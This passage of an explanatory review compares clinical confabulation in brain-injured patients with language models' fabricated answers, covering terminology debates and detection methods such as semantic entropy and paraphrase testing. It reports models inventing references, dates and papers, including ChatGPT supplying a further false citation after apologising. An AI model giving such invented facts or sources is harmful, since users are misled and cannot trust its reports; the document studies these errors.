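Schnider argues that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain above the eye sockets, normally signals when a memory does not belong to present reality, and that these patients have lost this filter. Without that signal, any thought that comes to mind seems to be about the present, so a patient may try to leave therapy because of a memory of an ordinary working day. The filter must act early, because in healthy people the brain's electrical response to a picture's first appearance in the second run differs from its response to the other pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Differences related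 to recognising a picture appear at 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the decision comes before recognition, the patients would have no experience of having made it, which would help explain their certainty.

Schnider connects the filter to extinction, in which an animal stops expecting a reward that no longer comes. The psychiatrist kept expecting to find her patients, though she never did. In another experiment, people had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients with reality confusion learned the rule as well as other patients with amnesia, but they had more trouble switching their choice when the target moved to the other face.

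The theory has limits, some of which Schnider points out. Most people with damage to this area never develop lasting confusion about reality, and almost all of those who develop it recover, though this can take many months. The picture test also seems to predict confusion less well when researchers choose patients by disease rather than matching them for severity of amnesia. Only a fairly small proportion of patients who produce momentary confabulations have a faulty filter, so the theory doesn't explain the type that clinicians report most often.

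### Is this a source error?

Johnson and Raye explained confabulation in 1998 as a failure of source monitoring. Deciding whether a picture appeared in this run or the last one seems to be a judgment about source. On their account, the psychiatrist's memory of her work could be genuine, and her mistake would be about when she did it.

Schnider disagrees, arguing that ordinary tests of source memory require conscious effort and use a different part of the frontal lobes. He also says they fail to predict who will confabulate spontaneously, citing unpublished data of his own and a 1997 study by Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor. According to Nahum and colleagues' summary of that study, the confabulating patient did not differ on source memory tasks from patients who did not confabulate. This result is awkward for the source monitoring framework because Johnson was one of its founders.

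One patient is very little evidence for a general claim. The comparison suggests that poor source memory is not enough to cause confabulation, but it might still do so in combination with something else, such as unusually vivid imagination or a low standard of evidence. Schnider's point about effort is also weaker than it looks. If most source judgements are fast, as the source monitoring framework holds, a test that demands effort may largely miss the ones that matter most.

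The best evidence for source failure comes from Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*. The three spontaneous confabulators they studied all had aneurysms of the anterior communicating artery, the same artery as the psychiatrist's. On Schnider's picture test, the three showed the pattern he had described. His theory led the researchers to expect that earlier memories would intrude into the present in a separate test of memory for when things had happened, but they did not. In a reality monitoring test, the patients tended to mistake events they had only imagined for real ones, an error that patients with the same kind of aneurysm who did not confabulate did not make.

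Confusion about time does not explain why a patient would mistake an imagined event for a real one, because the imagined event never happened. Turner and colleagues concluded that the patients had a broader problem with source monitoring, which included confusion about time. The sample was only three patients, but the comparison with similar patients makes it hard to attribute the problem to the aneurysm alone.

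Schnider has a possible reply, because his theory also covers imagination. He proposes that the filter marks thoughts as fantasy before the brain stores them again. When the filter fails, a fantasy goes into memory in the same form as a real event, and the patient later remembers it as real. Some of Schnider's patients remembered living through events they had only talked about. He therefore considers filtering a likely precondition for source monitoring.

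The two accounts therefore differ over when the error happens. For Schnider, the memory is already wrong when the brain stores it, whereas in the source monitoring framework the person can misjudge an ordinary memory when retrieving it. Patients who have recovered could help decide between the accounts. They should still mistake things they imagined during their illness for real events if the error happens at storage, but those mistakes should largely disappear once their judgement returns if it happens at retrieval.

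### Memories that feel right

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch attributed confabulation to failures in how people search their memory and check what they find. In this strategic retrieval account, a faulty memory comes to mind and the patient fails to reject it. Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and their colleagues later emphasised a fast check that comes before any deliberate one. They called it the feeling of rightness, an intuitive sense that a retrieved memory is correct. If a false memory brings the same feeling as a true one, the patient has no reason to examine it further.

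*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that fits the emphasis on searching. Patients with prefrontal damage recalled slightly fewer events than healthy people and used no spontaneous strategy to put them in order, but they described the events they did recall in as much detail as healthy people did. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, recalled fewer events and much less about each. The study did not focus on confabulators, but it shows that people can have trouble finding memories whose details are still intact.

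There is less evidence that confabulation comes from a failure of deliberate checking. Some studies have linked confabulation to poor executive function, meaning the planning, switching and self-control that deliberate checking would need. But when researchers matched patients for severity of amnesia, the behaviourally spontaneous confabulators had no worse executive function than the others. This result counts against a failure of deliberate checking as the main cause, but less against a faulty feeling of rightness, because that feeling does not depend on effort.

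A feeling of rightness can accompany any retrieved information, even facts with no date or place attached. The theory therefore predicts confabulation about general knowledge, which neither reality filtering nor source monitoring was meant to explain. Moscovitch, Gilboa and colleagues found such errors when confabulating patients talked about historical events or retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Reality filtering doesn't account for mistakes in retelling a fairy tale, because they don't involve confusing the past with the present.

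*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reports a stricter test, in which participants judged whether statements were true, including one that put Moses on the ark instead of Noah. Because each statement supplied an answer, participants didn't have to search for one, so the task mainly tested whether they noticed errors. The researchers also varied how close in meaning the false element was to the true one, from very similar to unrelated.

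Everyone accepted more false statements when the impostor resembled the right answer. Patients had more trouble than healthy people with related impostors, whether or not they confabulated, but only the confabulators accepted unrelated ones unusually often. Failing to notice that Moses has replaced Noah is an ordinary slip, since both are biblical patriarchs. Someone who accepts an unrelated name seems to have lost even a rough sense of what fits, and that error concerns the content of a claim rather than its origin.

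These results seem to conflict with Dalla Barba and La Corte's observation that confabulators can usually answer questions about public facts, such as what happened to Princess Diana, but the tasks differ. A question about a well-known fact may bring one strong answer to mind, whereas the statement about the ark contains a wrong answer that the listener has to reject. Patients could therefore do well on the first task and badly on the second.

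The study of general knowledge is closest in content to language models' errors, because models mostly fabricate facts about the world rather than memories of their own past. But the patients in that study accepted false statements that somebody else had written, whereas a model that invents a journal article also has to produce the false content.

### Habits and wishes

Confabulations are rarely pure invention. Schnider (2003) found that even stories that seem invented contain elements of true events. In a study by La Corte and colleagues, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre, and the most common type drew on habits. For example, when asked what they did yesterday, hospital patients often say they went to work or had dinner at home as usual.

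Dalla Barba and La Corte attribute confabulation to a disturbance of temporal consciousness, their term for the awareness of having a personal past, present and future. Normally, they argue, it gives access to unique events, while general knowledge, including knowledge of one's habits, relies on a different form of consciousness. In confabulators, the memory of the unique event is missing or out of reach, so a habit takes its place, and the patient experiences "I usually go to work" as "I went to work yesterday". The same process would explain false statements about the present and future, which a disorder of memory alone would not obviously cause.

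This idea long had little experimental support, and Nahum and colleagues complained that supporters of temporal theories had proposed no specific experiments. Dalla Barba's group has since carried one out. Patients studied some items once and others four times, and later had to tell the two apart. Confabulators mistook repeated items for items they had seen once, while other patients with amnesia did not. The experiment reproduces the proposed confusion well, but mistaking a repeated item for a single one is quite different from wrongly believing that one went to work.

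MG's story is harder for the theory to explain, because there is no evidence that he had ever taken a friend to a neurology department. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the brain supplies the best plausible explanation of the patient's situation. This suggestion is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any plausible story could then count as either a habit or an explanation.

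Researchers also disagree about the role of the hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that confabulation requires at least part of the hippocampus to survive, and that complete destruction on both sides causes amnesia without confabulation. Schnider replies that patients with extensive hippocampal damage can still confabulate, citing cases that include limbic encephalitis. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that in one such case the inflammation was severe on the left but only mild on the right. A confabulating patient with no working hippocampus would settle the matter, but the damage in the one published candidate is not clearly documented.

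Other researchers think that wishes influence what patients say. Martin Conway proposed that confabulation helps people keep a coherent picture of themselves after an injury. In *Confabulation* (2005), Fotopoulou tested whether motives influenced the content of confabulations in 13 patients with severe forms, and she and her colleagues later reported a bias towards pleasant content. Patients' belief that they are back at work fits this bias. But it is hard to see a wish behind the belief of one man in the study by Nahum and colleagues, who thought he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, although both regularly visited him in hospital.

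In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) gave 19 healthy people the repeated-picture test with pleasant and neutral photographs while recording their brain activity. The electrical sign of reality filtering was equally strong for both. This suggests that pleasant material does not weaken the filter, but a photograph of a pleasant landscape means much less to people than the wish to have their old life back. Schnider accepts that motives may affect the content of false ideas and how readily patients talk about them. If so, the motivational theory would explain why a patient tells a particular story, but not why the patient believes it.

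### How much does source failure explain?

The answer depends on how broadly one defines a source. If source memory is the ability to say which speaker or which list an item came from, it does not seem to distinguish confabulators, though the published evidence is thin. If it includes everything that separates one occasion from another, or an event from a thought, it also covers the second run of the picture test, the imagined events and the habits that patients mistake for single days. But under this broad definition, reality filtering and disturbed temporal consciousness no longer compete with source failure as explanations, and instead become proposals about how the source judgement breaks down.

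Even the broad version does not cover the errors about general knowledge. People who accept an unrelated name in the story of the ark may still be right about where they learned the story. The evidence from intrusions in word lists is mixed. Most of the 42-year-old woman's wrong words could be traced to earlier tests, so they look like source errors, but she never confabulated in conversation. Source errors can evidently be frequent without producing the rest of the syndrome.

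Source failure also better explains how a false belief starts than why it lasts. A healthy person with a vivid memory of Frank at a party stops believing it after remembering that Frank was out of town. The psychiatrist was surrounded by evidence against her belief and still left to see her patients. Schnider's idea of failed extinction directly addresses why such a belief persists, while a source theory must add that the slow check has also failed. It is therefore worth asking whether language models keep repeating a fabrication when the context contradicts it, as well as whether they can identify its source.

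## Is "hallucination" or "confabulation" the better name?

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose calling language models' errors "confabulation" instead of "hallucination". They point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience, which a language model can't have because it has no senses and no known awareness. It does produce details that are wrong but fit the question and the patterns it has learned, without detecting that they are wrong. Psychiatrists call this confabulation when a patient does it without meaning to deceive. Smith and colleagues admit that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative than "hallucination".

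Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, repeat the point about sensory experience. They also think "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental disorders. They note that the word need not imply illness, because healthy people confabulate too, for example when they embellish a story without realising it.

"Confabulation" is probably the better name for a text-only chatbot's fabrications, but the argument for it proves less than it seems to.

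### Voices and inner speech

Smith and colleagues define hallucination by what the person experiences, but researchers who study its causes often describe it as a source error. According to a leading account of the voices that many people with schizophrenia hear, the person fails to recognise their own inner speech and hears it as somebody else's. That is a failure of reality monitoring, which Turner and colleagues also found in their three confabulating patients.

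Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*, tested 35 patients who heard voices every day despite treatment. A computer presented 16 words one at a time, each after an instruction to listen to the word or to imagine hearing it. Straight afterwards, the patients classified each of those words and eight new ones as heard, imagined or new. The researchers defined the externalisation bias as the share of a patient's errors on imagined words that were "heard" answers. A patient who got four of the eight imagined words wrong, three of them by answering "heard", would score 75%.

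The researchers also measured the paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex. Patients with a shorter fold on the right side had a stronger bias (a correlation of −0.38 with fold length) and identified sources less accurately (0.43). This links the errors to a region that other studies connect to reality monitoring in healthy people. But everyone in the study heard voices, so it can't show that voice-hearers make more of these errors than other people. The test also had only eight imagined words, so a single answer can change a patient's score substantially.

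Better evidence on that point comes from a meta-analysis by Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues (2022), *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis*. Patients with hallucinations did worse than patients without them on only a few measures. They made more externalising errors (by 0.41 standard deviations) and more errors with imagined (0.50) and auditory (0.28) material.

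Individual studies agree less well. *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* notes that the clinical studies in an earlier meta-analysis had a median of 30 participants, which is enough to estimate only very strong associations with any precision. In *Is it inside my head?* (2026), 23 patients with schizophrenia were worse than 24 healthy people at identifying the source of imagined words, but the two groups did not reliably differ in the direction of their source errors.

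The largest study here, *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), tested 1,394 people. Those who reported more hallucinatory experiences were no worse at remembering sources, but they had more false alarms when listening for a sound. This partly fits a prediction in *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991). If people who hallucinate mistake their own thoughts for outside events, they should need less evidence to decide that something came from outside, but be as able as other people to tell the two apart. In the general population, then, hallucination may have more to do with judging in the moment whether a sound is real than with remembering later where a word came from.

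A failure to track sources therefore doesn't by itself separate confabulation from hallucination. The clearest remaining difference is that a person who hears voices has an experience like hearing, while a confabulating patient doesn't have to. This difference doesn't help much in classifying the errors of a system that may have no experiences.

### Errors in reading sounds and images

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with speech recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text. Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording contains silence, noise or unclear speech. People who hear voices are also more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. De Boer and colleagues conclude that text models confabulate, while speech recognisers do something closer to hallucinating.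 They stress that the likeness is functional and that the software doesn't hear anything.

Models that read images can make a similar error. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports a clinical finding absent from the image. This would resemble misperception if the model's activations represented the finding as present in the image. The model could also be guessing from what such images usually show, and a reader could not tell which had happened from the written report alone.

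The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry reject both clinical names. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (2024), they object that hallucinations occur during perception, whereas a chatbot's output is language production, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action. The objection works well for invented birthdays but less well for Whisper, because a transcript is meant to report what is in a recording. Pantsar and Fabry also overlook the inner-speech account, according to which a hallucinated voice is the person's own language production.

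### Plausible and not meant to deceive

Smith and colleagues' claim that models' errors are fluent and plausible is easy to accept. Sui and colleagues make a bolder claim, that the errors reflect something like the human urge to tell stories. They used a classifier trained to recognise stories on Reddit to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely true and false replies from three collections of dialogues were to be stories. False replies averaged 0.620 against 0.518 for true ones in the first collection, 0.658 against 0.561 in the second, and 0.655 against 0.638 in the third.

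But people wrote the replies in the first collection and some in the second. In the third, where ChatGPT wrote all the false replies, the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. More story-like replies also scored higher on a measure of coherence, but this association explained almost none of the variation in coherence. The results are weak evidence that models share the human impulse to tell stories.

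The absence of an intention to deceive also does little to single out confabulation, since a broken thermometer that gives false readings has no such intention either. Clinicians use this criterion to distinguish patients from liars, which makes sense because the patients believe what they say. Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, say that people genuinely believe the stories they confabulate and may maintain them against counterarguments.

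Chatbots often abandon their claims much more easily than the psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy to see her patients. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for papers that linked antipsychotic treatment to the thalamus. It supplied five references, three of which Emsley could not trace. When told to check an incorrect one, it apologised and gave a "correct" reference that was also wrong, and a third attempt was no better. Emsley also cites reports of ChatGPT insisting on its inventions, so it does not always back down.

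Pantsar and Fabry argue that confabulating about the past means seeming to remember an event from one's own life, and chatbots have no such events to remember. That definition is too strict, because confabulating patients also make mistakes about history and fairy tales. The objection that models may lack beliefs is harder to answer. If a model has no convictions, its words may resemble a confabulating patient's, but it has no matching state of mind. Smith and colleagues say an advantage of "confabulation" is that it does not imply subjective experience, but in clinical use it usually does.

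### Misremembering and confabulating

Philosophers of memory use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) discusses Sarah Robins's proposal to distinguish it from misremembering. On her view, someone who falsely remembers "needle" from a list of related words is misremembering, because the error depends on information they have kept from the real list. Someone who confabulates has kept no information from the event they describe, often because it never happened. Robins compares misremembering to a visual illusion, in which someone sees a real scene inaccurately, and confabulating to a hallucination. The two rival names for machine errors are therefore closer in this literature than the dispute over them suggests.

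Some false references look more like misremembering. When a model names a real paper and its first author but invents the other authors, it has evidently retained something of the original. By contrast, the article on avatars by John Smith and Jane Doe doesn't match any real paper.

Michaelian objects that Robins's scheme makes every confabulation false. The process that usually gives a patient false memories could occasionally produce a true one by luck, which Michaelian calls veridical confabulation. Robins's scheme would have to class this as relearning, which happens when, for example, someone reads about a forgotten event in their diary and then believes they remember it. Michaelian therefore asks not whether information survives but whether the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce mostly accurate memories in normal conditions.

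| Account | Condition | Accurate memory | Inaccurate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | Information from the event survives | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Robins | No information survives | Relearning | Confabulation |
| Michaelian | The process is reliable | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Michaelian | The process is unreliable | Veridical confabulation | False confabulation |

To make room for relearning, Michaelian adds a further condition, which is whether the content came from the person or from outside.

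Suppose DeepSeek-V3, asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, had picked a date in autumn and happened to be right. It had no record of the date and nobody had supplied it, so the answer would be neither remembered nor relearned. "Veridical confabulation" is a good name for such a lucky fabrication.

Reliability is harder to apply to a model than to a patient, however, because the result depends on which questions are counted. A model might get 98% of famous people's birthdays right and guess the rest, with a one in 365 chance of being right each time. If nine in ten questions are about famous people, it is right about 88% of the time. By that measure the process is reliable, and a lucky guess about an obscure person would count as remembering. If only questions about obscure people are counted, the model is right 0.3% of the time, and the same guess is a confabulation. Philosophers call this the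 generality problem. The narrower count seems right here, since the model's success with famous people doesn't support its answer about an obscure one.

Michaelian also separates clinical confabulation from source monitoring errors. One of Dalla Barba's patients, SD, said he had won a running race the day before and that his prize was a piece of meat, placed on his right knee. He had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. Michaelian attributes the story to a damaged memory system that combined real elements unreliably. In experiments, healthy people imagine having been lost in a shopping mall and later remember it as real. Michaelian treats this as a source monitoring error in a system that is working properly.

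An invented birthday has something in common with both. Like SD, the model produces bad content to begin with, but Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that it would do so even if its training had gone as planned. Someone who calls the birthday a confabulation in Michaelian's sense is therefore not claiming that the model has lost track of a source, which would need separate evidence.

### "Bullshit", "source amnesia" and "fabrication"

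The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that "bullshit" describes ChatGPT's output better than "hallucination" or "confabulation". They call speech "hard" bullshit if the speaker means to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" bullshit if the speaker is merely indifferent to truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reason, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to be convincing. They conclude that in both cases it produces at least soft bullshit, even when its output is true.

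The account has two strengths. It doesn't treat errors as a special malfunction, and it fits the finding that benchmarks reward guessing. But developers also train models to be accurate, and Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models can bullshit but suitable guardrails can prevent it. In Fisher's view, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference more than half the time, which suggests that it isn't indifferent to truth in every output. Calling everything a model writes bullshit also hides the difference between a birthday it has retained and one it has made up.

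In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) prefer several psychological terms for different errors. One is source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where they learned it. They asked the model LLaMA-2 to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead matter, and then to cite a source for its description. It cited and summarised a paper that did not exist. This is closer to a source error than an invented birthday is, because the false claim is about where information came from. But the model may never have had a single source to forget, and it could have invented the paper in the same way as any other reference.

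Emsley prefers "fabrications and falsifications", the terms US research authorities use for making up data and manipulating it. Both words suggest misconduct in that context, and Emsley accepts "confabulations" if one assumes no malice. Sui and colleagues cite the editorial in support of "confabulation" without mentioning this condition. Usage has since loosened, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* uses "fabrication" for creating sources, data or testimony that do not exist, specifying that the word does not imply human-like intent. The word also does not specify a mechanism, which is an advantage while researchers still disagree about it.

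Some critics object to clinical terms in general. Østergaard and Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry cite, call hallucination a "highly stigmatizing" metaphor because it links a symptom that people live with to a faulty product. The same complaint should apply to "confabulation", which names a symptom of dementia and Korsakoff's syndrome. If it does less harm, that is probably because fewer people know what it means. Sui and colleagues offer no evidence of how patients feel about either word.

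Pantsar and Fabry themselves object that such metaphors obscure how chatbots work. They point out that researchers define both conditions in many ways, and that people and chatbots are categorically different. The second reason would also rule out comparing the mind to a machine, which they accept can be illuminating. A comparison can be useful if the people making it name a specific process that works similarly in both.

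### What the choice changes

A name can lead developers to try the wrong fix. If a system misreads its input, cleaner input should help, and de Boer and colleagues suggest better signal processing for speech recognisers. For text models, they suggest checking answers against retrieved documents or other models. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that connecting a chatbot to a database will solve the problem, because the added material may only make the chatbot's text more convincing. If Hicks and colleagues are right, developers need to change what they reward in training.

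Smith and colleagues liken a language model to a left hemisphere that confidently produces falsehoods because the right hemisphere is damaged, and suggest that human supervisors could take over the right hemisphere's role. Having a doctor check a model's output is sensible whatever causes the errors, but the anatomical analogy adds little, because neither Schnider's theory nor the source monitoring account of confabulation depends on damage to the right hemisphere.

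The choice of word also affects which errors researchers count. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question, so an error that the model repeats every time doesn't count as one.

Veridical confabulation also affects scoring. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each, has learned 60 of the answers and guesses the other 40. It should get about ten of those right by luck. A developer who counts only false answers would report an error rate of 30%, although the model had no grounds for 40% of its answers. Without the options, nearly all of those ten lucky answers would be wrong.

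## What do a model's wrong answers look like under repeated questioning?

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Repeating a question can reveal things about an answer that are not apparent from a single reply, and two groups of researchers have based definitions of "confabulation" on repeated questioning. Their definitions cover different errors, although Yarin Gal of Oxford belongs to both groups.

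### Answers that change by chance

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices between tokens. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, it sometimes names the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

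Their method measures how much the meaning of an answer varies. The researcher asks the same question about ten times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The semantic entropy of the question x is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

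where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. In the main version, this comes from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. When researchers can't see those probabilities, they use the share of answers in each group instead, which works about as well.

Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday ten times, with 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. Then

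SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different dates would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Semantic entropy measures the lack of a stable answer, not falsehood. The calculation does not use the correct date, so the score would be 1.03 whether the birthday was 3 July or in autumn. Semantic entropy therefore also flags questions that a model answers correctly by luck, which Michaelian calls veridical confabulation.

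Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on older models, including LLaMA 2 and Falcon, with questions from five datasets. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, a statistic called AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691, because each rephrasing counts as a different answer.

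In a test on longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with few biographies online, and these were split into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The variation in its answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can treat consistent answers as different. When LLaMA 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method wrongly reported uncertainty. More importantly, the method can't detect errors that a model repeats every time. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said the most dangerous failures come when a system is confident and systematic.

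A consistent answer can also be a guess. A model with no record of an obscure Norwegian may give Norway as the person's birthplace every time, because that is by far the most likely answer for any Norwegian. The entropy of its answers would be zero, although the model has no more record of the person's birthplace than of their birthday. Guessing is easy to see with birthdays because no date is much more likely than another, so the guesses vary.

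### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim and colleagues vary the wording of the question as well as the random choices. They take a question that a model got wrong and try a set of variants with the same meaning and no added hints. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the error as expressed uncertainty. They call the error a confabulation only if every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty.

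They tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question, combined with different instructions and different settings for choosing tokens. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so their recommended protocol uses ten. It also has the software always or nearly always pick the most likely token. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

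The researchers labelled answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small models by current standards, gave to trivia and other short factual questions. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The table gives their labels with ten paraphrases and the average results for the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty. "Allowed" means that one of the model's instructions was to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

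| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, "I don't know" not mentioned | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, not mentioned | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed by detectors, allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, not mentioned | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, allowed | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

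Allowing "I don't know" removed most of the confabulations, but a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough to change the label. A model could invent an answer to nine paraphrases, answer "I don't know" to the tenth and still count as having expressed uncertainty. The models asserted the remaining confabulations every time, and the detectors missed half of them. Results varied widely between individual methods, so the averages are rough.

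The methods corrected far fewer confabulations than semantic illusions. This may simply follow from the definition, since a confabulation is an error that resists correction. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the difference also appeared with methods that don't use paraphrasing. This only partly answers the objection, because an error that persists under one kind of change is likely to persist under others. Their results for methods that supply outside information are more informative, because an error caused by a missing fact should be easy to fix by supplying the fact. Those methods corrected only about 20% of confabulations. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

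The category of semantic illusions may credit models with knowledge they don't have. The name comes from the question about Moses and the ark, and it implies that the model has the right answer stored somewhere. But for half of these questions, Gemma answered correctly on no more than about 17% of the variants, and Llama on no more than about 13%. Some of those right answers could be luck. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, and the guesses were independent, it would be right at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and at least once in 30 tries with probability 79%. The researchers found that the labels levelled off as they added paraphrases, which suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation. Counting how often the model answers each variant correctly would still be safer than accepting one success as proof of knowledge.

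### One word for different errors

The two definitions depend on different facts about an error, and all four combinations are possible. The last column assumes that the model first answered incorrectly and never expressed uncertainty.

| Behaviour | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer every time, however the question is worded | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
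| Gives a different wrong date each time and never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Switches between right and wrong answers to the same question | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always gets one wording wrong and another right | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

The sotorasib example belongs in the third row, so one group's standard example of a confabulation is a semantic illusion by the other group's definition. A widely repeated misconception would usually belong in the first row.

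Farquhar and colleagues also attribute their kind of confabulation to a lack of knowledge, while Kim and colleagues suggest that theirs comes from absent or inaccessible memory. Neither pattern reliably shows that knowledge is missing. A model that often gives the right variant of KRAS has presumably learned something about the drug, and a model that always repeats a misconception may have learned it very well. The case for missing knowledge is strongest in the second row, which includes the invented birthdays, and the two definitions agree there.

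The 2024 meaning is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, describes confabulation as giving arbitrary or inconsistent answers without enough knowledge. A reported confabulation rate therefore means little unless the researchers say which behaviour they counted.

Both definitions have a drawback for comparing models with patients. The psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy to see her patients repeated the same false belief, so by the 2024 definition she would not be confabulating. She comes closer to fitting the definition by Kim and colleagues, but they chose it to predict which errors are easy to correct, and it includes misconceptions that a model has copied from its training text. Neither definition depends on whether the model has mistaken the source of an answer.

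### Kopelman's types in a small model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to apply clinical categories directly to models. It starts from Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation and replaces the clinician's judgement with three measurements. The entropy of the model's token probabilities stands for how confidently it delivers an answer, and a measure of elaboration stands for how much of a story it tells. The third is the gap between the model's self-reported and actual confidence, which the paper treats as a sign of failed self-monitoring.

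The test used 200 answers to trivia questions from a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers ran the model with and without its reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The categories agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 examples, with a kappa of 0.71.

With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated 66% of the time. The paper classed 29% of all answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked ones. With reasoning off, the model refused to answer 69% of the time. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without it, so reasoning produced more right answers and more fabrications. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would show the improvement but not that the model had almost stopped saying "I don't know".

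The paper's clinical labels are less useful than its measurements. Every answer was a reply to a trivia question, so all of them were provoked in Kopelman's sense. The paper uses "spontaneous" to mean a confident and elaborate style, which a patient's provoked answers can also have. The model also could not act on its answers, as a patient might by packing a suitcase for parliament, which is the kind of behavior Schnider looked for. The sample is small, and a model of this size can answer few trivia questions correctly, so the switch from refusing to answer to inventing answers may not occur in much larger models.

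### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers can take the confidence from the model's token probabilities or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It says it is 90% sure of ten answers and gets seven of them right, and says it is 50% sure of the other ten and gets four right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

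ECE = ½ |0.7 − 0.9| + ½ |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.15

The Brier score instead takes each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = [7(0.9 − 1)² + 3(0.9 − 0)² + 10(0.5)²] / 20 = 0.25

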